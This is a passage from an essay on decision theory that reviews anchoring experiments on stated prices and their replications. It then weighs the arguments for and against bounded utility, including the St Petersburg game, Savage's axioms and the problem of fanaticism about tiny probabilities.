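Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices. Suppose a student might pay anything from $5 to $30 for the average wine and from $10 to $50 for the rare one. At $25, she might or might not buy either bottle. If she happens to say she would buy the average one, she then has to value the rare one at more than $25 to be consistent. Her first answer is largely arbitrary, and her later answers follow sensibly from it.

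The students may have been guessing what a keyboard costs, so the experimenters turned to something without a market price, a high-pitched scream played through headphones. They played it for 30 seconds to 132 people, mostly students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They then asked some people whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and others whether they would do so for 50 cents. After that, everyone named the lowest payment they would accept for 10, 30 and 60 seconds of the noise, in nine rounds. The 10-cent group asked for 40 cents on average and the 50-cent group for 60. Both groups wanted more money for longer noises, and the gap between the groups showed no sign of closing as the rounds went on.

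The effect persisted when the noises lasted up to ten minutes and the starting price came from social security numbers. People with numbers below the median asked for $3.55 on average, and the rest asked for $5.76. The order of the questions also mattered, since people asked for $5.16 for the ten-minute noise when they priced it first and $7.15 when they had already priced two shorter noises.

Competition didn't remove the effect of the starting price either. In an auction, people in small groups bid against each other to be paid for listening to noises, after being given a starting price of 10 cents or $1. Bids within each group moved closer together, but the gap between the low-price and high-price groups remained. On average, the winners earned 8 cents per noise after the low starting price and 59 cents after the high one.

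Some comparisons were more stable than the prices. When people ranked the noise among ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus or having a blood test, their social security numbers made no difference. Starting prices also had no significant effect on whether people preferred the noise to having a finger squeezed in a vice.

The effect also appears when no money is involved. In the last experiment, 59 people tasted a mixture of vinegar and a sports drink. Half then considered whether they would rather drink some of it or hear the noise for one minute, and the other half considered the same choice with three minutes of noise. When they later chose among many durations, the one-minute group would put up with an average of 82 seconds of noise to avoid the drink, and the three-minute group would put up with 162 seconds.

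This matters for utility functions because the experiments changed the rates at which people traded money for noise and noise for vinegar. Each participant could still be coherent if they kept to the rates they had settled on, but two people with the same tastes might have different utility functions because their social security numbers differed. Ariely and colleagues conclude that people's choices can be consistent without revealing their "true" preferences.

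They also suspect that the consistency is narrow. A student with a high number might put a high price on the wine but be no more willing to give up a book for it. If she prices the wine above the book and still chooses the book, no single utility function fits both her prices and her choice. The same is true of the people who put a higher price on the gamble they had rejected.

### Attempts to repeat the results

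Other researchers have repeated these experiments with mixed results. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis (2012) tested 78 students with similar products, using random numbers from a computer. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) reports that Fudenberg's team found no significant effect for any of the six products. For the four products most like the original ones, students with the highest numbers offered a little less than students with the lowest.

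Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated the first noise experiment with 116 students in Bologna. On average, people asked for 19.6 euro cents after the 10-cent question and 25.2 after the 50-cent question. This 29% gap was about half the size of the original and could easily have arisen by chance. Like the original team, they counted every answer above 100 cents as 101. Without this adjustment, the gap disappeared. They stressed that theirs was one small experiment and that the original data had been lost, which made a proper comparison difficult.

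They argued more broadly that a surprising result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. Suppose one in ten ideas in a field is true, ten teams test each idea, and each team has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. By their calculation, the first positive result has only a 22% chance of being right. Two successful replications raise this to 91%.

Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson replied in a 2013 post on the blog Data Colada, *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, that the Bologna results were too imprecise to show a failure to replicate. Nearly half the prices were 10 cents or less, so a low starting price had little room to push them down. Rounding could also hide an effect, since someone whose price doubled from 3 cents to 6 because of a high starting price might say 5 in both cases. In percentage terms, the data were compatible with an effect larger than the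 original. Relative to the effect of making the noise longer, the effect of the starting price was about as large in Bologna as in the original study. The reply is convincing about the noise experiment, but it doesn't explain why the 2012 study found no effect with ordinary products.

Yoon and colleagues looked for an explanation in how researchers had run the studies. In one experiment, 116 students, some in class and others in a laboratory, took their starting price from either their social security number or a deck of numbered cards. Neither the setting nor the source of the number made a significant difference. On average, each extra dollar in the starting price added 19 cents to what people would pay. Students with the highest numbers offered between 26% and 86% more than those with the lowest, depending on the product. This effect was clear but much smaller than the original. It also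 appeared in a later experiment where each product had its own random price, even when people first recalled what they had paid for similar things. Across 30 product results from five studies, the average correlation between the starting price and what people would pay was 0.27.

In *On the effect of anchoring on valuations when the anchor is transparently uninformative*, Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2019) made the randomness of the anchor as obvious as possible. Each of 316 students in Amsterdam rolled a ten-sided die twice to produce a price between €0 and €9.90, and decided whether to sell a bottle of wine for that amount. They then named the lowest price they would accept. Students with high rolls asked for €6.07 on average and students with low rolls for €5.79, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The researchers had estimated that a study this size would have a 99% chance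 of detecting the effect they expected.

Ioannidis and colleagues also compared 19 studies in which people's answers had real consequences. Starting prices had a sizeable effect where people might have thought the number was informative, and no effect where it was plainly random. In two earlier experiments that used social security numbers, 34% and 15% of participants said they had considered the numbers informative. Ioannidis and colleagues therefore suspect that people are too quick to treat numbers as information. Someone who takes a random number as a clue to what a wine is worth has changed a belief, but may value the wine's taste exactly as before.

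The evidence for this explanation is thin. Only two of the 19 studies, the team's own and the one from 2012, used numbers that the team classed as plainly random. The team classed the numbered cards as possibly informative because the instructions didn't rule it out, though it is hard to see how anyone could learn about chocolates from a card drawn from a deck. Beliefs about shop prices can't explain the noise results, since nobody sells that noise, but people may have taken the experimenter's 50 cents as a hint about what it was reasonable to ask. On balance, irrelevant numbers often affect the prices people state, but by less than the first experiments suggested, and perhaps not at all when people know that the numbers are random.

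### From prices to terminal values

Even the smaller effect shows that orderly choices needn't come from an underlying value. An economist who saw only how the business students priced one wine relative to another, or a long noise relative to a short one, would have inferred that they had settled tastes. Anyone who treats Ruth's consistent answers as proof of a settled utility function could make the same mistake.

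But prices for chocolates and noises are weak evidence about what people value for its own sake. Most people want a keyboard for what they can do with it, and how much they should pay depends on what else they could buy, which they may never have worked out. Few people have ever had to set a price for listening to a scream. A person could be bad at setting both kinds of price and still have no doubt that she wants her sister to live. She might be less sure how much of her own health she would give up to save her, and the vinegar experiment suggests that this sort of exchange rate could be open to influence.

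Yoon and colleagues mention a 1989 study by Eric Johnson and David Schkade, in which starting numbers affected the odds at which people found a gamble as good as a sure gain. Ruth's 0.7 for sixty years with close friends is an answer to this kind of question. She might have settled on 0.6 if the first gamble we offered her had given a 40% chance of the best life, or on 0.8 if it had given a 95% chance. Either number would fit a coherent set of preferences.

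She could find out how much the starting point matters by answering several times, from a different starting point each time. Suppose her answers for sixty years with friends ranged from 0.6 to 0.8, and she saw no reason to trust one more than another. She could still be confident that she prefers that life to ninety years without friends, which scores only 0.2. The starting point would matter in closer cases, such as whether to give up a guaranteed sixty years with her friends for a treatment with a 70% chance of the best life and a 30% chance of the worst.

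## The case for an upper limit on utility

Ruth's best life has a utility of 1 only because it was the best of the four we offered her. If she would like a hundred and twenty years with close friends even more, we must give that life a utility above 1, and we might have to give two hundred years a higher one still. Nothing so far determines whether these numbers level off.

Suppose Ruth's utility for a ninety-year life is 1, and every further year adds 0.01. Each life then has a finite utility, but a long enough life can exceed any given number, so her utility is unbounded. Suppose instead that the first extra decade adds 0.1, the next 0.05, the next 0.025, and so on. She still prefers the longer of any two lives, but her utility is bounded because the total never reaches 1.2.

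Neither version includes an outcome of infinite utility. If eternal life had infinite utility, Ruth would give up any finite life for the slightest chance of it, and the continuity axiom rules that out, just as it ruled out putting friendship absolutely first. The arguments for an upper limit apply even when every outcome has finite utility, as long as those utilities can rise without limit.

### The St Petersburg game

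Nicolaus Bernoulli raised the problem in 1713, and the mathematician Gabriel Cramér later simplified it. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. The player wins $2 if that happens on the first flip, $4 if it happens on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* gives the expected payout as

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

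In the St. Petersburg game, each possible prize adds a dollar to the expected winnings, and there are infinitely many possible prizes, so the expected winnings are infinite. A person who maximised expected dollars would give everything they own to play, despite a three-in-four chance of winning $4 or less. An older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry quotes Ian Hacking's guess that few of us would pay even $25.

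Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolaus's cousin, replied in 1738 that an extra dollar matters less to someone who already has many. If utility is the logarithm of the prize, the game is worth the same as a guaranteed $4. But in 1934 Karl Menger pointed out that the problem returns if the prizes grow faster. With logarithms to base 10, prizes of $100, $10,000, $100 million and $10 quadrillion have utilities of 2, 4, 8 and 16, and the expected utility is again 1 + 1 + 1 and so on.

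The same trick works against any unbounded utility function. However slowly the function rises, some outcome has a utility of at least 2, another of at least 4, another of at least 8, and so on, and those outcomes can serve as the prizes. They needn't be money; Ruth's could be extra years with her friends. The trick fails only if utility has an upper limit. If no prize can have a utility above 100, the first six prizes contribute 1 each, all the later ones together contribute 100/64, and the game's expected utility is about 7.56.

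The philosopher Richard Jeffrey dismissed the puzzle, arguing that anyone who offers the game is lying because no bank could cover every prize. But the bank will only ever owe a finite sum, which it could raise after the coin has landed. Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson add that the problem spreads to other choices. If Ruth thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the offer is honest, its expected utility is still infinite, because a billionth of an infinite expectation is infinite. And if both tea and coffee leave her some tiny chance of playing the game, both have infinite expected utility, so the theory can't rank one above the other.

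*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) explains that the game also has no fair price. For someone who values every dollar equally, it is worth more than any finite sum, because a shortened game that stops after n flips is already worth n dollars. Yet she would be foolish to trade something she values above every finite sum, such as true love, for a ticket to play, because the game is certain to pay only a finite amount. So nothing she could have for certain would be exactly as good as the ticket. Inventing new kinds of number for utility doesn't help, because a certain outcome with any such utility would still be either better or worse than the ticket.

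### Which theorems require a limit

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't require an upper limit on utility, provided that each prospect has finitely many possible outcomes. Someone who ranks such prospects by expected years of life, counting each year as one unit of utility, satisfies all four axioms. The St Petersburg game isn't a problem for this person because it has infinitely many possible prizes, so it isn't among the prospects they rank.

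The newer Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry disagrees, arguing that utility must be bounded because continuity excludes anything of infinite value. But for the person who counts years, every outcome has finite value even though utility has no upper limit. The argument works only if the game is among the prospects being ranked. Someone who values the game above every shortened version of it would then prefer any chance of playing, however small, to $2 for certain, which violates continuity.

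Savage's theory, which *A summary of Savage's foundations for probability* sets out, includes the St Petersburg game. In his theory, an option is any assignment of outcomes to the ways the world might turn out, and a person must rank every option. His axioms also guarantee events that work like repeated coin flips. If utility has no limit, one can assign outcomes to these events to form a St Petersburg game, and the person must rank it too.

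Savage's axiom P7 extends his theory to gambles with infinitely many outcomes. Roughly, if A is at least as good as every outcome B could produce, then A is at least as good as B. Peter Fishburn proved that this harmless-sounding axiom, together with the others, implies that utility is bounded.

The proof compares two games. G has prizes with utilities of 2, 4, 8 and so on, and G+ is the same except that it pays 4 instead of 2 when the first flip is heads. G is worth more than any finite amount and every prize in G+ is finite, so G is better than each of those prizes. By P7, G is then at least as good as G+. The same reasoning makes G+ at least as good as G, so the two are equally good. But G+ pays more half the time and never pays less, so Savage's other axioms make it strictly better. An unbounded utility function therefore leads to a contradiction.

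Savage had not foreseen this result, and mentioned it only in a footnote to his second edition. Wakker (1993) writes in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models* that it left people asking what was wrong with the axioms. That reaction is natural, because Savage hadn't set out to make any claim about how much people can value something.

### Infinitely many good bets

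In 1999 the philosopher Vann McGee argued that people with unbounded utility can be led into a certain loss. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, present his bets in a form like this, where someone tosses a coin until it lands tails and the payoffs are units of utility:

| | Tails first on toss 1 | On toss 2 | On toss 3 | On toss 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
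| Chance | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| Bet 1 | +3 | | | |
| Bet 2 | −4 | +9 | | |
| Bet 3 | | −10 | +21 | |
| Bet 4 | | | −22 | +45 |

The bets go on in the same way forever, and each is favourable by itself. The second, for example, has an expected value of ¼ × 9 − ½ × 4 = ¼. But anyone who accepts them all loses 1 overall, no matter when tails first comes, because each win is one unit smaller than the loss on the next bet. If tails never comes, which has probability zero, they lose 1 on the first bet. With bounded utility, the trader would eventually run out of prizes large enough to make the next bet attractive.

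*Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, a defence of bounded utility, concedes that nobody has time to accept infinitely many bets, but quotes McGee's reply that it would be surprising if rationality worked only for people with finitely many choices to make.

In *Trust in Bayes*, Yudkowsky replies that the infinite case is unlike the finite ones. The first bet above is worth 1.5, and as Ruth adds more bets, the expected value of her package rises towards 2. Only the infinite package is worth −1. If its value isn't the limit of the finite values, Yudkowsky sees no reason why the rational choice should be the limit of the finite choices. He compares Ruth's situation to an offer to pay you any whole number of dollars you name. Every number is worse than the next one, but it would be silly to name none, and sillier to conclude that there must be some amount of money beyond which you don't want more.

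He also argues that a limit on utility wouldn't prevent this sort of trouble. Suppose Ruth's utility can never exceed 1. Someone offers her half a unit today, then offers to replace it with three quarters tomorrow, then with seven eighths the day after, and so on. Every exchange is an improvement, but if she always accepts, she never receives anything. Arntzenius and colleagues make a similar point with a story about Eve, who may take as many pieces as she likes of an apple that Satan has cut into infinitely many. Taking any given piece makes her better off, whatever she does about the others, but if she takes infinitely many, God expels her from the garden, which is a disaster. There is only one apple, so unlimited value can't be the cause of the problem.

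Neel Krishnaswami, commenting on *Trust in Bayes*, objected that a limit has an advantage. With bounded utilities, he said, the expected value of the package equals the sum of the expected values of the bets, so a person can safely judge bets one at a time. The examples of the endless exchanges and the apple don't remove this advantage, but nobody will face a situation where it matters, and it seems a weak reason for Ruth to care less about something.

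Russell and Isaacs found a case in which two choices are enough to guarantee a loss. Lin, who values every dollar equally, holds a ticket for a St Petersburg game. A stranger across town has a ticket for a separate game with its own coin, and offers to swap tickets and add $100. The trip costs $50. Both tickets have the same chances of winning each prize, so Lin goes. On the doorstep she learns that the stranger's ticket has won $16. Her own ticket, whose result she doesn't know, is worth more to her than any finite sum, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have refused the swap after any other result too, and she could have worked this out before she left.

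If Lin looks ahead, she will stay at home, but Russell and Isaacs describe another version in which she loses money even when she looks ahead. The stranger now plans to visit Lin, tell her what her ticket has won and offer to swap tickets, this time if she pays $100. Lin knows that whatever she hears, she will be disappointed and agree. She would rather keep her ticket and lose $50 than have the other ticket and lose $100, so she pays $50 to prevent the visit, even though she could have let the stranger come and refused to swap.

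Eve's excuse was that she had no best plan, since she could always take one more piece. Lin can't use this excuse, because she had a good plan, which was to keep her ticket and spend nothing. Arntzenius and colleagues offer another excuse, that people who can't bind their future selves may lose money without being irrational. But as Russell and Isaacs point out, this would equally excuse people who lose money in finite cases. Anyone who thinks that ordinary money pumps reveal a fault in Ruth's preferences should also be worried about Lin's.

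### A prospect that is better than itself

All these arguments use expected utility somewhere. A contributor to LessWrong removed it, along with most of the axioms, and still derived a contradiction. The proof needs only three conditions:

- Antisymmetry: nobody prefers A to B and also B to A.
- Unbounded values: there is an endless series of outcomes L₀, L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on. An even chance of L₁ or L₀ is better than L₀, an even chance of L₂ or L₀ is better than L₁, an even chance of L₃ or L₀ is better than L₂, and so on. Measured from L₀, each outcome is more than twice as good as the one before.
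- Dominance: replacing every part of a prospect with something better makes the whole prospect better, even if it has infinitely many parts.

For Ruth, L₀ might be ninety years with her friends, and the others might be longer and longer lives. Now consider the prospect

G = ½L₀ + ¼L₁ + ⅛L₂ + 1/16 L₃ + …

By the condition on unbounded values, an even chance of L₀ or L₁ is better than L₀, so she can improve the first part by making that replacement. In the same way, she can replace L₁ with an even chance of L₀ or L₂, and L₂ with an even chance of L₀ or L₃. If she does this all the way along, dominance implies that the result is better than G. The result is

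½(½L₀ + ½L₁) + ¼(½L₀ + ½L₂) + ⅛(½L₀ + ½L₃) + …

Together, the brackets give L₀ a chance of ¼ + ⅛ + 1/16 + … = ½. The first bracket also gives a ¼ chance of L₁, the second a ⅛ chance of L₂, and the third a 1/16 chance of L₃. So the result is ½L₀ + ¼L₁ + ⅛L₂ + 1/16 L₃ + …, which is G. This makes G better than itself, which violates antisymmetry.

The proof doesn't assume that Ruth has a utility function, that her preferences are transitive, or that she can compare every pair of prospects. The contradiction would remain even if she left nearly everything unranked, including the piano and the boat, as long as she made the comparisons in the three conditions.

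The proof adds up only probabilities, which are all positive and sum to one, so their order makes no difference. One reader had suspected it of illegally rearranging an infinite sum, which can make 1 appear to equal 0.

If Ruth stops after three replacements, she has a real improvement, because the chance of L₃ has risen from 1/16 to 1/8 and the chance of L₀ has fallen from 1/2 to 7/16. Each further replacement halves the probability she has moved, but moves it to an outcome more than twice as good, so the improvement never shrinks. It disappears only when she has made all the replacements. Dominance for finitely many parts is therefore quite safe, and the argument depends entirely on extending it to infinitely many.

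The contributor also gave a version with a weaker form of dominance, for people who think outcomes can be arbitrarily good and arbitrarily bad. Under this form, if every part of a prospect is better than some fixed outcome, the whole is better too, and likewise for worse. Suppose a prospect offers utilities of +1, −3, +9, −27 and so on, with chances of ½, ¼, ⅛, 1/16 and so on. The contributions are +1/2, −3/4, +9/8, −27/16 and so on. If we pair the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, every pair is negative, so the prospect is worse than getting 0 for certain. If we instead leave the first on its own and pair the second with the third, the fourth with the fifth, and so on, every part is positive, so the prospect is also better than getting 0 for certain. A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* noted that −1 + 2 − 3 + 4 − … has the same problem, and that mathematicians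 respond by saying that some sums have no value rather than by declaring that there is a largest whole number.

### Keeping the values and changing the rules

Yudkowsky's *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008) is the best-known rejection of a limit. Answering McGee, he wrote that "the utility function is not up for grabs" and that he loved life without any upper bound. In his view, decision theory is supposed to serve what people value, so when one of its rules conflicts with those values, the rule should change.

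A person can always prefer a longer life and still have bounded utility, as Ruth's shrinking decades showed. If her utility is unbounded, she must also accept certain gambles. For any chance above zero, there is some number of extra years that would make her prefer that chance of getting them to one extra year for certain. Arntzenius and colleagues imagine Methuselah with roughly these preferences and find them perfectly coherent. If Ruth's preferences are like his, she could adopt a bounded function only by wanting something else. But the slogan leaves open which rule she should drop instead, and dropping any of the candidates has drawbacks.

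She could decline to apply the theory to troublesome prospects. Wakker thinks the main mistake in Savage's system was requiring people to rank every possible option. He drops that requirement, keeps Savage's other axioms, and obtains an unbounded utility function that covers prospects whose expected utility is finite. Fishburn (1975), in *Unbounded Expected Utility*, had already given axioms for a similar result. These theories can handle many prospects with infinitely many outcomes. For example, if the St Petersburg prizes had utilities of 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, there would be no upper limit on the utilities, but the game's expected utility would be 2.

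Without an upper limit on utility, the theory covers Ruth's choices only if her beliefs give them finite expected utility. If she thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that her lifespan follows the St Petersburg pattern, her entire future has infinite expected utility, and the theory no longer covers it. She could insist that enormous outcomes are improbable enough to keep the sum finite. Perhaps they are, but that is a claim about the world, and it would be odd to believe it in order to make decision theory work.

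In *Utility need not be bounded*, Kennaway proposes a less drastic change to Savage's axioms. He starts with options that have finitely many outcomes and adds infinite ones as limits of these, much as mathematicians define the area under a curve by approximating it with simpler shapes. Some curves have no definite area, but nobody concludes that numbers must therefore have an upper limit. Every set of preferences that satisfies Savage's axioms also satisfies Kennaway's, and so do some with unbounded utility. Kennaway allows the St Petersburg game, which has infinite utility, but excludes games whose value depends on the order in which their terms are added. One such game is the Pasadena game, where the first heads on flip n pays 2ⁿ/n if n is odd and charges that amount if n is even. Adding the terms in the usual order gives an expected value of about 0.69, but reordering them can give any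 other number.

Kennaway accepts that for infinite games he has to give up Savage's rule that a gain in some cases and no loss in others is an improvement. The Petrograd game, for example, is the St Petersburg game with one extra unit added to every prize. Both games have infinite utility, so his theory ranks them equally, although the Petrograd game is certain to pay more.

One critic objected that Kennaway had made the problem easy by excluding the hard cases, even though some people give those cases a small probability and have preferences about them. Kennaway replied that Savage's axioms exclude even more, since they don't allow anyone to value the prizes in a St Petersburg game without limit. This is a good answer to someone who offers Savage's theorem as proof that utility is bounded, but it doesn't help someone who thinks she might face the Pasadena game and wants to know what to do.

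Ruth could also keep ranking infinite prospects but replace dominance over infinitely many parts with a weaker principle, stochastic dominance. One prospect stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. This principle depends only on the final probabilities. The replacements don't change G's probabilities, so stochastic dominance can't rank G above itself. Unlike Kennaway's theory, it also ranks the Petrograd game above the St Petersburg game.

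But stochastic dominance leaves many easy comparisons unsettled. If the Petrograd game is changed to pay one unit less than the St Petersburg game when the first heads comes on the hundredth flip, it is still almost certain to pay more, yet neither game stochastically dominates the other. Mark Colyvan suggested comparing the games flip by flip and averaging the differences, which gives the right answer here but fails if the differences are themselves infinite. With stochastic dominance, Lin would also still make her trip across town and still refuse to swap once she knew the other result, because she would have given up the rule that she should already have any preference she is certain to have after learning something.

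The contributor who devised the proof was so disturbed by the idea of giving up even the weaker form of dominance that they suggested no longer using probabilities to describe uncertainty. They later became more sympathetic to giving up dominance. That seems the more sensible choice for someone who wants to keep unbounded values, because the problem arises only in going from finitely many replacements to infinitely many.

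### A fact about values or about the formalism

These proofs show that some combinations of principles are impossible, but they use no evidence about what anyone actually values. A person can respond to them by changing the principles. If Ruth's preferences between prospects with finitely many outcomes satisfy the four axioms and have no upper limit, she has a utility function in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense. She can't have one that also ranks every infinite prospect in the way Savage required.

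Ruth could rely on the world to set an upper limit on utility only if she were certain that it contains finitely many possible outcomes. It probably does, since there may be a limit to how much a region of space can hold and for how long, and one of those outcomes would then have the highest utility. But the slightest chance that lives could be longer than any limit she names would bring the infinite prospects back.

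The proofs could still give someone a reason to accept a limit if she has no settled view about very large prizes. Most people have never considered whether they would trade a guaranteed century of life for a tiny chance of a trillion years, and someone forming that preference for the first time might reasonably choose one that is consistent with dominance. Someone who already has a firm preference would need a different reason to accept a limit.

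People give differing reports on whether their own values have an upper limit. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* reports that when its author imagines better and better worlds, the improvements get smaller and seem to approach an optimum, and it calls this more persuasive than McGee's bets. Yudkowsky says that no amount of life or fun would be enough for him. Both may be right about themselves, but people have little practice at imagining lives of a trillion years, and improvements that seem to shrink may only be getting harder to picture.

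## What an upper limit costs and where it might lie

An upper limit on utility would free Ruth from the contradictions about infinite prospects, but she would have to turn down some bets that look very good. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a person on their deathbed who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works with probability 0.999. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket offers a number of years written as a one followed by 50,000 zeros, but the chance that it works is less than one in 10²¹, and the person dies that night.

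Each swap multiplies the years of life by ten and lowers the chance of getting them by only 0.1%, so refusing any single swap seems foolish. But accepting every swap means trading a guaranteed year of life for almost certain death.

### Timid, reckless or non-transitive

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory for ranking such prospects has at least one of three unattractive features:

- It is timid: in some cases no gain, however large, makes up for a tiny fall in the probability of a payoff.
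- It is reckless: for any sure payoff and any chance above zero, there is some finite payoff so large that the chance of getting it is better than the sure thing.
- It is non-transitive, as Ruth's preferences between Leeds, Hull and York were.

If a theory isn't timid, then for any ticket Ruth holds, some larger payoff would justify accepting a 0.1% smaller chance of winning. (The argument also works with a smaller reduction and more swaps.) She starts with a certain hundred years and keeps swapping. After about 27,600 swaps her chance is below one in a trillion, and with enough swaps it falls below any positive number we name, while the payoff remains finite. Each ticket is better than the one before. If the theory is transitive, the last ticket is better than the certain hundred years, which makes the theory reckless.

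The proof doesn't use the concept of utility, so Ruth can't avoid its conclusion by giving up the idea of a utility function. If she maximises expected utility, her preferences are transitive. She is then timid if her utility has an upper limit and reckless if it doesn't.

### Where Ruth would stop

Let Ruth's utility for x extra years be u(x) = x/(x + 100). It rises with every year but never reaches 1. The expected utility of deal n is 0.999ⁿ × u(10ⁿ):

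| Deal | Years | Chance | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.9970 | 0.9064 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.9960 | 0.9861 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.9950 | 0.9940 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 0.9940 | 0.9939 |

She accepts the first five deals and refuses the sixth. She would rather keep 100,000 years than take a 0.1% lower chance of ten times as many.

Her stopping point depends on the constant, which is 100 here. She accepts the next deal as long as her present ticket offers fewer years than 899 times the constant. With a constant of 10 she would stop at deal 4, and with 1,000 at deal 6. Raising it from 100 to just 112 would make her accept the million years.

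The constant is the number of years that gives her half the maximum utility. If it is a hundred, she would take a certain hundred years over a coin toss between nothing and any number of years. If she would accept that toss for a trillion years, her constant must be higher. More such questions might narrow it down, but the starting point could again sway her answers, and she has no experience of lives this long to correct them. The proofs in favour of a limit don't help either, because any limit would satisfy them. The shape of the curve is a further choice, since many other formulas also level off.

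### Strange choices near the limits

A limit also affects choices at ordinary odds. Suppose a coin toss will give Ruth a trillion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Someone offers to raise the trillion years to 10⁸⁰ if she accepts one more second of misery on tails. If x years of misery have a utility of −x/(x + 100), she should refuse, because a trillion happy years is already so close to the limit that the additional years are worth less to her than avoiding that second. Beckstead and Thomas, who give a similar example, find this much caution implausible.

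With misery, a lower limit makes Ruth take wild risks instead. A certain thousand years of misery has a utility of −0.909. A 90% chance of a trillion years of misery and a 10% chance of none has an expected utility of about −0.900, so she should prefer the gamble. It is hard to believe that anyone should, and Beckstead and Thomas doubt that extra years of misery become less bad as they add up. Ruth could have an upper limit without a lower one, but she would then be reckless about misery, accepting a thousand years of it for certain to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance of some much longer period. Unlimited bads would also lead to the same contradictions as unlimited goods.

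### People in distant galaxies

So far the limit has applied to Ruth's own life. If it applies to the value of the whole world, her choices can depend on people she will never meet or affect. Suppose the value of x happy lives is x/(x + 100), and she can either create 100 happy lives for certain or toss a coin to create 300 or none. If nobody else exists, the safe option is better, with a value of 0.5 against an expected 0.375. If 900 happy people live in a galaxy beyond her reach, the safe option has a value of 1,000/1,100, or about 0.909. The coin toss leads to either 900/1,000 or 1,200/1,300, which average about 0.912, so it is now the better choice.

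Beckstead and Thomas show that any timid theory has more extreme implications if distant lives count. Suppose there is an even chance that a quadrillion happy people live in that galaxy. One project would create as many happy people here as you like, but only if the distant people exist. Another has a one-in-ten-trillion chance of creating a quadrillion people here, but can succeed only if the distant people don't exist. By the same formula, the second project is better, because the first adds people only when the world is already almost as good as it can be.

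The obvious principle to set against this is separability. It holds that if one prospect is better than another, it remains better when we add the same distant prospect to both. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, shows that this principle leads to trouble of its own. Let W be a lottery that creates 2, 4, 8 and so on happy lives with chances of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, like the St Petersburg game. Lotteries X and Y have the same chances of creating 1, 3, 7 and so on, so W is better than either. Now use one extra coin to link them:

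| Extra coin | X creates | Y creates | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1 | twice W's number, minus 1 | twice W's number |
| Tails | twice W's number, minus 1 | 1 | twice W's number |

If X is here and Y is in a distant galaxy, separability implies that replacing each with W is an improvement. But two copies of W also create twice the number that W does, so the result is exactly as good as before.

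So if only the number of happy lives matters, separability conflicts with stochastic dominance, which ranks W above X and Y. Russell considers applying separability only to prospects with finitely many outcomes. That avoids the contradiction and still counts against timid theories, but it is unclear why distant lives should be irrelevant only in those cases. Another possibility is to limit nearby and distant value separately, then add the two values. Distant lives then make no difference to choices about nearby ones, and the theory is still timid. But once value in the distant galaxy is close to its limit, no number of extra happy people there can make up for a large loss here. This approach also requires deciding where "nearby" ends.

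### In defence of recklessness

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues that we should accept recklessness, which Wilkinson calls fanaticism, at least about moral value. Suppose you can spend $2,000 either on preventing one death from malaria for certain or on research into running minds on positronium, an exotic form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has a minuscule chance of leading to infinitely many blissful lives. Fanaticism favours the research however small that chance is, provided infinitely many blissful lives are better than any finite number.

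Wilkinson finds this counterintuitive too, but doesn't trust intuitions about small probabilities. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when its false-positive rate was one in a hundred as when it was one in a million.

Wilkinson argues that multiplying every payoff by the same number shouldn't change which prospect is better. Ruth's formula breaks this rule. She prefers an even chance of ten extra years to one year for certain, but prefers a certain thousand years to an even chance of ten thousand. Wilkinson accepts that people can reasonably break the rule for dollars or apples, since a person's hundredth apple may be worth less than the first, but not for value itself. The argument is persuasive if we already know that every life or year adds the same value. But for Ruth that is the question at issue, and extra years, like apples, may be worth less to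 her the more she has.

The argument Wilkinson thinks strongest relies on how little archaeologists know about the ancient Indus Valley. Suppose a risky project, considered on its own, is no better than a safe one. With the right kind of uncertainty about how well life went in the valley, the risky project gives a better chance of reaching any given level of total value, so it is better by stochastic dominance. But if known facts about the distant past can't affect the ranking, researchers who discovered exactly how well life had gone would conclude that the risky project was no better after all, whatever they had found. Wilkinson thinks it absurd to hold a ranking that you know you would withdraw if you learned more.

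Russell replies that recklessness has the same fault, because it produces gambles like Lin's St Petersburg ticket, which are bound to look worse once their holders learn the result. The premises of the Indus Valley argument therefore contradict each other. Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* (2023) defends a related argument about ancient Egypt against Russell's objections.

Recklessness also makes infinite payoffs hard to ignore. If a tiny chance of a huge finite payoff is better than a sure good, the same chance of an infinite payoff should be too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants are almost certain that infinite value is impossible. These descendants could build a magnificent utopia, but as long as any doubt remained, they would probably put nearly all their resources into research on how to achieve infinite value.

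### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Perhaps Ruth could treat a chance of one in a trillion as no chance at all. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested something like this in 1714, and the philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have defended versions of it. Monton points out that people live only once. Maximising expected happy years may work well over enough repetitions, but nobody will live long enough to repeat a one-in-a-trillion gamble until it succeeds. Wilkinson replies that moral choices are different, because many people make them and some of the gambles will succeed. Monton's point still applies to choices about one's own life.

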